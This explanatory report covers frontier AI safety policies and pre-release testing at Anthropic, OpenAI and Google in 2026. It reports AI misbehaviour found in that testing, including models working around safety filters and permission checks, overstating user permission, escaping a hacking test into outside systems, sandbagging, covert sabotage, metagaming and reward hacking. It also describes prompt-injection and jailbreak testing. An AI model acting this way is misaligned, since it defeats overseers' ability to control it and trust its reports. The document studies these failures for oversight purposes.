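According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. By early 2026, Anthropic was having trouble telling whether its models had reached that level. On 10 February, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had done so, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

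Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The central change was that, for each threshold, the policy now has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and another for what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's column mostly lists measures it is confident it can carry out. The industry column describes what a developer should be able to show, usually a strong argument that neither users, nor anyone who steals the AI system, nor the system itself will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic uses these recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

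Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so a company that stops alone removes only its own contribution. If the others carry on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

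Two kinds of document partly replace the old commitment. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic publicly grades itself on them and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. One goal, due by January 2027, was to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programmes combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for this, compared its findings with those from the reward programmes and marked the goal complete in October 2026.

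Anthropic's risk reports cover all the models it has released, along with any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its protections, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose where it departed from practices described in the previous report. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument on misalignment in numbered claims, one of which is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Readers can dispute a particular step in such an argument, which they couldn't do with a bare statement that a model was below a threshold.

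### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics said that it did. A promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and competition increases what it could lose. On this view, the company gave up the promise because of the same competition that made it worth having, and did so before facing the situation it feared. People had good reason to take the commitment at face value, since Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision described the company as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

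One reply is that the commitment was never unconditional. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which defends the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself. This reply answers the accusation of a formal breach, but it doesn't much help an employee, customer or official who relied on the headline promise and never studied the exceptions.

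Another reply is that Anthropic can still pause. It added a sentence saying so in April 2026, after readers questioned the wording of version 3.0. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no rule requires it. But any company can pause without a policy. The old commitment told outsiders in advance when Anthropic should pause, so they could object if it didn't.

The deeper disagreement is about what a pause by one company would achieve. If rivals simply took over its customers and staff, the world might be no safer, as Anthropic fears. If the pause embarrassed them into acting, or led a government to step in, it could do a lot of good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy responsible practices because recruits and customers ask for them, and says the effect is stronger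 when a leading company sets the example. This is in tension with the case for the February change, because if good practices spread this way, a pause by a leading lab might spread too. It might not, since pausing is a far bigger sacrifice than publishing a report, but no leading lab has paused for long enough to find out.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept some firm commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. If it has, or will imminently have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own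 are weaker. If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that protection, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

Neither duty to delay applies in a close race where at least one serious competitor is careless. This is arguably the most likely case, and Anthropic had it in mind when it rewrote the policy.

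OpenAI requires safeguards but may lower them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. The company wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it listed no conditions like OpenAI's.

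### Two thresholds that companies reached in 2026

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), although it had already concluded that Astra might be at that level for cyberattacks. The existing framework called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI held back many training runs and tests but let some Astra training continue under tighter security. It released the model on 3 September, four weeks after its preliminary finding. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether those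 protections met a Critical standard, which the 2025 framework does not define.

Anthropic's case concerned the automation of AI research. One way to reach its threshold is for progress to double in speed, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, a lab in a normal year trains with three times as much computing power and uses it three times as efficiently, so its effective compute grows ninefold. If the lab made two years of such progress in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is a much larger speedup, in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

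On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended securities filing and found no separate announcement. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold by itself. Deciding on expectations avoids waiting for evidence that research has sped up, which arrives only after the research is done, but it leaves outsiders with little to examine. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had met the threshold,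 though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

For this threshold Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and complete logs of critical development work, which AI systems will search for signs of sabotage by people or other AI systems. Its recommendations for the industry go further, calling for controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around. Neither the plans nor the recommendations include an automatic pause. On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had no written duty to do this unless one of the competitive situations in its policy applied.

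## What labs test before a public release

A system card is the fullest public record of what a lab checked before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has more than 200 pages. About 30 cover the catastrophic risks in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and nearly 50 cover alignment. The rest deals with subjects such as cybersecurity, child safety, political bias, the model's possible welfare and its performance on ordinary work. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests.

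Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser blocks, and Anthropic gives access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The company kept this arrangement for the next version, which it released on 9 November and described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For version 5.1, the main checks came out like this:

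| Danger | What Anthropic tested | Result | Bar | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Help for someone with a basic technical background | Could be meaningful | "CB-1" threshold | Reached |
| New biological and chemical weapons | Ability to stand in for rare experts | Falls short, with some uncertainty | "CB-2" threshold | Not reached |
| Automated AI research | Ability to do researchers' work and speed up progress | Well below staff; speedup in line with the trend | A doubling of the pace of progress | Risk is low |
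| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Strongest of any model Anthropic had released | No threshold in the scaling policy | Filters need a wide safety margin |
| Manipulation | A simulated influence campaign, run by a version without safeguards | Within the range linked to a danger level | "Tier 2" threshold | Inconclusive |
| Misalignment | Automated audit and monitoring of internal use | Slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Earlier Claude models | Risk is low, no longer very low |

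### Tests of dangerous abilities

For known weapons, testers can check whether a model gives a beginner correct help with something experts already know how to do. There is no answer key for inventing a new weapon, so Anthropic also gives specialists an open-ended problem to work on with the model and has other experts grade their reports. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of such an exercise for Mythos 5.2. Sixteen people took part in each of two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare-earth elements.

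The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in one scenario and fourteen in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that it was very useful for literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. This supported the verdict that it had not reached CB-2.

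The estimates of time saved are weaker evidence than the feasibility scores. Participants and graders both had to guess how the participants would have done without the model, whereas the graders could judge feasibility from the finished reports. A control group doing the same work without the model would give a firmer estimate of time saved. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict but wants to know how high the scores would have had to be for Anthropic to reach the opposite one.

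To test for cyberattack capabilities, Anthropic had version 5.1 search for flaws in real software, including the Firefox browser, and try to exploit them. The model matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's set of tests and did far better than Opus 5 on almost all of the published ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports a score of 100% on one of these, ExploitBench. Based on its own cyber tests, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level of its framework, which triggered specific duties. Anthropic has no such level for hacking, so it used its results to help decide how to set its filters.

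For AI research, labs try to measure how much a company's own models speed up its progress. Anthropic looked at where Mythos 5.1 falls short of its researchers, the model's results on internal tasks, several general measures of the company's pace of work, and a trend line of overall ability. It judged the model to be well below its research staff. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

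"Sustained" and "attribute" leave a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a company's progress doubles in a year when it also buys more chips and hires more researchers. Two careful employees could give very different estimates of how much of the gain came from AI. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3. An estimate like that is compatible with the model having reached the threshold or not. Anthropic decided that it probably had not, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

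### Drawing out full ability

The reliability of these results depends on how thoroughly testers look for everything the model can do, a process evaluators call elicitation. Because refusals can hide what a model knows, labs keep separate versions for testing. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which it used in the simulated influence campaign. For other tests, it generally uses Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to see what the public will experience.

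OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate filters around them. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it gave outside biology testers one version with the biology filters off and another, called "railfree", with neither the filters nor the trained refusals, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Testers can use the railfree version to measure the model's knowledge. The version with only the filters off shows whether the model refuses on its own, and the production version shows what an ordinary attacker would face. A lab that tested only the production version couldn't tell a safe model from a dangerous one behind a good filter, and the difference would matter if someone stole the weights and ran the model without the filter.

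In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks testers to report whether refusals hid the behaviour they were looking for and whether the model earned credit through reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring. For example, a model asked to break into a program might instead find the expected answer in a file the testers left within reach. A count of successes can be too low because of refusals or too high because of shortcuts, so testers also have to read what the model did.

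A third distortion, which is harder to spot, is that a model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of it when monitoring Mythos 5.1 during internal use. However, the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. The company took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could sandbag without being caught when testers told it to. Neither finding suggests that the models do this on their own initiative, but a low score on a dangerous task is less reassuring when the model could have produced it deliberately.

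### Tests of safeguards

A lab that finds dangerous capabilities in a model needs safeguards that hold up under attack. OpenAI attacked Astra with its production filters switched off, so these tests measured only the model's own resistance, which is one layer of its protection. In the simpler test, Astra faced a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and hacking, which AI systems trained as attackers had written to get past older GPT models. Astra refused a high proportion of them and did better than its predecessors, though OpenAI pointed out that the older models were bound to do badly on prompts designed to beat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that the model hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

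In a tougher test, the attacker could read Astra's replies and change its approach over several turns. OpenAI measured how often the model withstood every attack in a series, which is a much higher standard than the average success rate. If each attack had an independent chance of success, a model that withstands 99% of attacks would withstand 100 in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). Real attacks aren't independent, because someone who finds a trick can reuse it, but a persistent attacker may still succeed against a model with an excellent average. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

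Another kind of attack, prompt injection, targets people who use AI agents. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, hoping that an agent will read and obey it. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures fell by a factor of about 18, to about 21 per 10,000 attacks.

Anthropic's main claim about Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards was that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the worst grade on its scale. This doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks or ones nobody had found. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic accepted more false alarms to get a wider margin of safety. Fable 5.1's filters block harmless requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's.

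Tests of everyday harmful requests gave mixed results. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions before each conversation. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with the ability to take actions on a computer and without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often. A lab can improve either figure by training the model to be more or less willing to help, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

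### Tests of alignment

Anthropic's largest alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI system puts the model into many invented situations and another grades what it does. The first system plays the users and supplies the results of the model's actions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse a little more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to believe people who said they had authorisation but couldn't prove it. It was less likely than previous models to ignore an explicit restriction or to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it more often agreed to state something it knew to be false when an operator told it to and the harm seemed small.

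Audits of this kind can cover far more situations than people could, but they find only behaviour that the auditing system provokes and the grading system detects. Anthropic discusses the audit's possible blind spots in a section of the card. It also used interpretability, the study of activity inside a model as it works, to check how far it could rely on its alignment assessment. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, its internal activity may reveal this when its words don't.

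Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 as it was used for real work inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of outputs, the model worked around a safety filter or a faulty permission check, sometimes after overstating what the user had allowed, or started helper agents with the permission checks turned off. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had a goal of its own. At a rate of 0.005%, ten million outputs would still include 500 such cases.

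In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", and it kept that estimate for Mythos 5.1. It said it had become less certain after recently disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The audit scores alone gave little reason for a higher estimate, since Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5.

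### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI has published a set of tests covering the full range of goals in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It describes these as a complement to the more detailed safety and capability tests it uses in release decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists some of those more detailed tests for Astra. They examined whether the model respects a reviewer that blocks its actions, heeds warnings or deceives users about its code, as well as what it does when a search tool is broken and how it behaves in a realistic workplace. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

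After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did, according to OpenAI. This is a large improvement, although a limited number of trials can miss rare failures.

It is also unclear how far good behaviour in such a test extends to other situations. A model trained on a problem and then tested on a similar one may have learned little beyond that particular lesson. OpenAI revised the alignment part of the card six days after Astra's release to address this. The company explained which tests it had written after training the model and how the test based on the incident was related to that training. It added that a test with no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every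 setting. The failures that remain, the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring also matter when interpreting the results.

To avoid confusion, OpenAI also removed a chart comparing models on "metagaming", its term for when a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. It added examples of this reasoning. OpenAI can count only the metagaming that a model puts into words in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. A more serious form is "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on its metagaming reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to show.

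This limit matters more for Astra than for its predecessor, because OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. If recorded metagaming fell from one model to the next, the newer model might be metagaming less or might be writing less about it. Astra could also sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It concluded that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading a model's chain of thought.

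OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that had already appeared that summer, when staff used a model built for long tasks. The company's existing tests had captured none of them, so it paused access to the model and wrote new tests. OpenAI is candid about the limits of its measurements, yet it advertised Astra as the world's most aligned model. That claim is hard to reconcile with those limits, especially as other companies measure alignment differently.

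### When a model reaches the top of a test

A capability test can rule out danger only if the model fails it. Suppose testers believe that anyone able to carry out a serious attack could solve all 50 problems in a set. A model that solves ten of them is probably not dangerous in that way. A model that solves all 50 might be barely capable of the attack or far beyond it, and testers can't tell which from the score. Evaluators call such a test saturated. Astra saturated ExploitBench, with a score of 100%, and a test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, with 99.99%. Mythos 5.1 saturated the simulated influence campaign.

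When models score near the maximum on a safety test, labs usually write a harder one. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. For everyday harmful requests, it replaced its standard questions with difficult conversations based on real use, chosen because its existing models had handled them badly. Harder tests make progress measurable again, but OpenAI warns that the new scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier system cards, so readers can't use them to track whether models are getting safer.

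In biology, OpenAI has begun to test skills closer to original research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of these experimental tests. In one, the company collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which the model couldn't have memorised, and asked it to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. Another test has the model devise new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and scores accuracy separately from originality. Such tests are harder to saturate, but they measure the danger less directly, because a model that predicts experiments well won't necessarily help a terrorist.

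If no harder test is available, the lab has to decide what to assume. OpenAI made the cautious assumption about hacking. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI rated the models High for cybersecurity in July, one level below Critical, and they could not complete an attack from start to finish in its tests. In August, after new test results and experts' assessments of Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability and began adding protections on that basis.

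In Anthropic's manipulation test, the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and because the model had been trying to influence simulated people. The use of simulated people is a good reason to doubt that the score shows real danger, since they may be easier to persuade than real people. Saturation is not reassuring, because a score near the top of a test built to detect an ability suggests that the model may have the ability and that the test can no longer show otherwise.

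Labs also use judgement, less visibly, when they compare a model with the one before it. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating months of work for every release, but small improvements add up. If every model were 10% better than the last, the eighth would be almost twice as good as the first (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95), even though each comparison would have found only a modest change. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint, and doubts that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

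Labs can also change the thresholds. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it had updated its definitions for automated AI research and new biological weapons since the previous report. A company may have good reasons for this, such as learning that a definition was too vague, but "not reached" may then not refer to the same level of danger from one card to the next.

### From results to a release

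The test results for Fable 5.1 and Astra affected the terms of release more than the decision to release the models. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1, so it released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The cyber results led to the wider margin in the model's filters. The higher estimate of misalignment risk did not stop the release because Anthropic still considered the risk low. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about its judgment that the model had not reached CB-2, but kept the existing protections rather than adding the stricter ones that CB-2 would have required.

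OpenAI went further with Astra because the model had reached the Critical level. It strengthened its protections against hacking and began to monitor every external use in which the model could operate tools, which took considerable computing power. Before the launch, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and that wider access for defensive work would follow. Its GPT-6.2 models received a different mix of ratings in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only the stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, was rated High for AI self-improvement.

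OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for tests that the company uses to assess a danger level and tests that are only informational, which helps readers see which results could have changed a rating. The biology tests "assess" whether a model is at the High or Critical level, while the tests for Critical hacking ability only "inform the assessment". The softer wording matches what happened in August, when experts' opinions counted alongside the scores.

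Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, describes Anthropic's process as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks this mostly leads to good decisions. Experts using their judgement can notice that a test was broken or that a model failed for a trivial reason. But outsiders can't check a decision against a rule if nobody wrote down beforehand what result would have changed it. A lab could use expert judgement and still publish, before testing begins, the scores at which it would expect to change its decision, then explain any departures from them.

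### What Google publishes, and what each lab leaves out

Google DeepMind publishes full results and plans for safeguards in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, according to its website. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, whereas Anthropic devotes more pages to misalignment than to any other subject in its safety checks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) is meant to provide only "essential information" on the model's limits, safeguards and safety performance, so it leaves out most of the evidence.

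The gaps in the companies' policies carry over into their tests. OpenAI doesn't rate its models for manipulation, Anthropic has no threshold for its hacking results, and Google's methods for testing whether a model would act against its users are less settled. Readers also can't translate one company's levels into another's. "High" at OpenAI and "CB-1" at Anthropic describe similar help with known biological weapons, but each company chose its own tests and its own definition of meaningful help.

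### Cards that came late or never

Labs have released some models to the public before publishing a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model. Two weeks later it still hadn't published a safety report, and critics said this broke promises it had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). When the card appeared, an AI governance expert criticised it as meagre. Google said it would publish a fuller report once for each model family.

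Other companies also published little that spring. Fortune found that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model frontier. OpenAI may have been right, but this exemption lets a company decide which models need a report by using its own definition of "frontier".

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had reported about their tests by July of that year. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described more than ten biology and chemistry tests over 16 pages and compared the model's results with those of people and other AI systems. Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro was moderately detailed. DeepSeek had reported no such tests for its R1 model.

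A late card can still be good evidence that a lab ran its tests before the release, if it gives dates. But outsiders lose the chance to object while the lab can still easily change its plans. This loss is greatest for a model with public weights, because the developer can't take them back.

Reporting once per model family creates a different gap, because a lab may adapt a model for coding or security work and the adapted version can behave very differently from the original. OpenAI has covered some later products by adding to an existing card. In September 2026, it added appendices to Astra's card for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for always-on agents called dots that run on Astra. The card's change log also records that OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding a mistake in the test setup.

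## Checks before training and before use inside the company

By the time a lab publishes a system card, its staff may have used the model for weeks. Anthropic's employees first got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published its assessment of the model's misalignment risk. Checks at release also miss any model that the lab doesn't release. Anthropic's August risk report covers one such model, known only as Model 2. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of a set of hard technical problems that Anthropic had already solved, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

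People can misuse or steal an unreleased model, and it may lack the protections it would have at release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for almost a year, until April 2026, about 50,000 outside workers giving feedback on Anthropic's models used them without bioweapon filters. A model can also cause harm by itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that OpenAI's models got out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites.

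Heavy use of a model inside a lab creates another danger. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to write code and generate data, and in their work on training, security and safeguards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) considers how a misaligned model could exploit such work. It might do poor safety research on purpose, hide a flaw in code for a later model to use, or corrupt the data that will train its successor. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to do most of the things Anthropic listed, so limits on its access weren't enough to rule them out.

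### Checks on a training run

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues found no public information about risk assessments before training. Labs have since written such checks into their policies. METR found that these policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. Anthropic's April update describes some of these checks.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on many automatically scored practice tasks, called environments. If a task rewards a shortcut, such as writing the expected answers into a program it was supposed to repair, the model learns to cheat and may also cheat when working for a customer. Before training, Anthropic looks for such shortcuts and for tasks whose scoring doesn't match their instructions. It found and fixed many faults before training Mythos Preview. The company hasn't measured how well this process works, though, and it knows that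 some faulty tasks got through.

Anthropic also checks whether any task could teach a model to seek power. It asks whether the task rewards far-reaching real-world goals, and whether gaining money, resources or influence would help the model score well. In April, no task scored highly on both questions, and staff who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing worrying. By August, a Claude model was grading all the training environments with a longer questionnaire. thezvi welcomes this check but points out that it assumes the model will do each task as its designers intended. A task that is impossible to do honestly might teach something different. Using one Claude model to vet the training of the next also gives the first model some influence over its successor, which is one of the dangers Anthropic wants to prevent.

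During training, Anthropic reviews a model's attempts at its tasks. It found that Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access when something blocked it, but saw no sign that the model had unexpected goals of its own.

These checks can catch only some kinds of misalignment. Anthropic lists five ways it can arise. If training rewarded the bad behaviour directly, or rewarded a small fault that led to worse behaviour elsewhere, Anthropic would expect to see traces in the tasks or the training data. It is much harder to detect a bad habit that the model picked up from its initial training text, or a wrong lesson it drew from examples that each look harmless. Anthropic expects these harder-to-detect problems to be less severe, because it sees no reason for them to add up to a consistent, hidden plan.

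The fifth possibility is that the model behaves well in training to hide its aims. Anthropic's answer relies partly on evidence that its models cannot keep secrets well enough to do this reliably. That argument weakens as models improve, and Mythos 5.1 did improve at carrying out side tasks in secret.

Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't consider the errors a significant danger at that model's level of ability, but said the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

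### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in training

On 28 September 2026, at about the time it paused training of its newest models, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. The guidelines have three parts, on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. A team would have to argue in writing that a run is safe before starting or continuing it, and so would have to defend its choices during training, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends.

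The technical part begins with training. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that OpenAI wants people and automated tools to review the training data, and AI agents to find and repair tasks that a model could cheat on. Staff should also track metagaming and adjust the graders that score the model's work. The rest of the technical part covers containment and monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring requires about 20% more computing power during development.

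The operational part concerns who can stop a run:

- A colleague who didn't write the safety case writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
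- The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether its claims are true.
- If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they have a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

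The third part applies after a serious misalignment incident. Researchers should look for the cause by experiment, such as removing one element of the training to see whether the behaviour goes away. Employees would get regular updates and could apply to see the original records. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings at the end of the investigation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that a lab should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so it can undo the effects.

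The dissent report may be the most useful of these ideas, because a team that has spent months preparing a run has a strong incentive to believe its own argument. The report's value depends on how experienced its writer is, how much time they have, and whether they can see all the evidence.

The vetoes may add less protection than one would expect from their number. If three reviewers each had a 70% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it about a third of the time (0.7^3 ≈ 0.34). In practice, they read the same document, work for the same company and feel the same pressure to keep up with rivals, so they are likely to miss the same flaws. One of them may also be the leader responsible for the run.

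### How far this falls short of aviation and nuclear power

Ideally, the documentation OpenAI wants to require would amount to a full safety case, a goal it calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

A safety argument is hardest to make during training. Engineers arguing that an aircraft is safe have a finished design, parts they can test to destruction and decades of accident records. A team arguing that a training run is safe has to make claims about a model that doesn't exist yet, using evidence from an earlier version. If the run works as intended, the new model will have abilities the earlier one lacked, and some of these could make the old evidence irrelevant. The team can reduce this problem by training in shorter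 stages and updating the argument after each, but it then has to finish the tests before the next stage begins.

There is also a gap in oversight. A nuclear operator has to convince a regulator who can refuse a licence, while under OpenAI's guidelines the people who can veto a run are the company's own leaders. Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments support outside organisations that could help with safety cases, and consider using the cases to judge whether companies comply with future rules. OpenAI could narrow the gap without waiting for a law by publishing the safety case for a completed run along with its dissent report. Readers could then see how serious the objections were and what the team did about them.

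In September, OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice and expected to keep changing them. It was also working on a framework to formalize them.

### Before staff can use a model

Anthropic's regular risk reports cover internal models that are risky enough, which always includes any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. Both rules concern only misalignment and automated research, so a model doesn't trigger a report just by being much better at biology or hacking.

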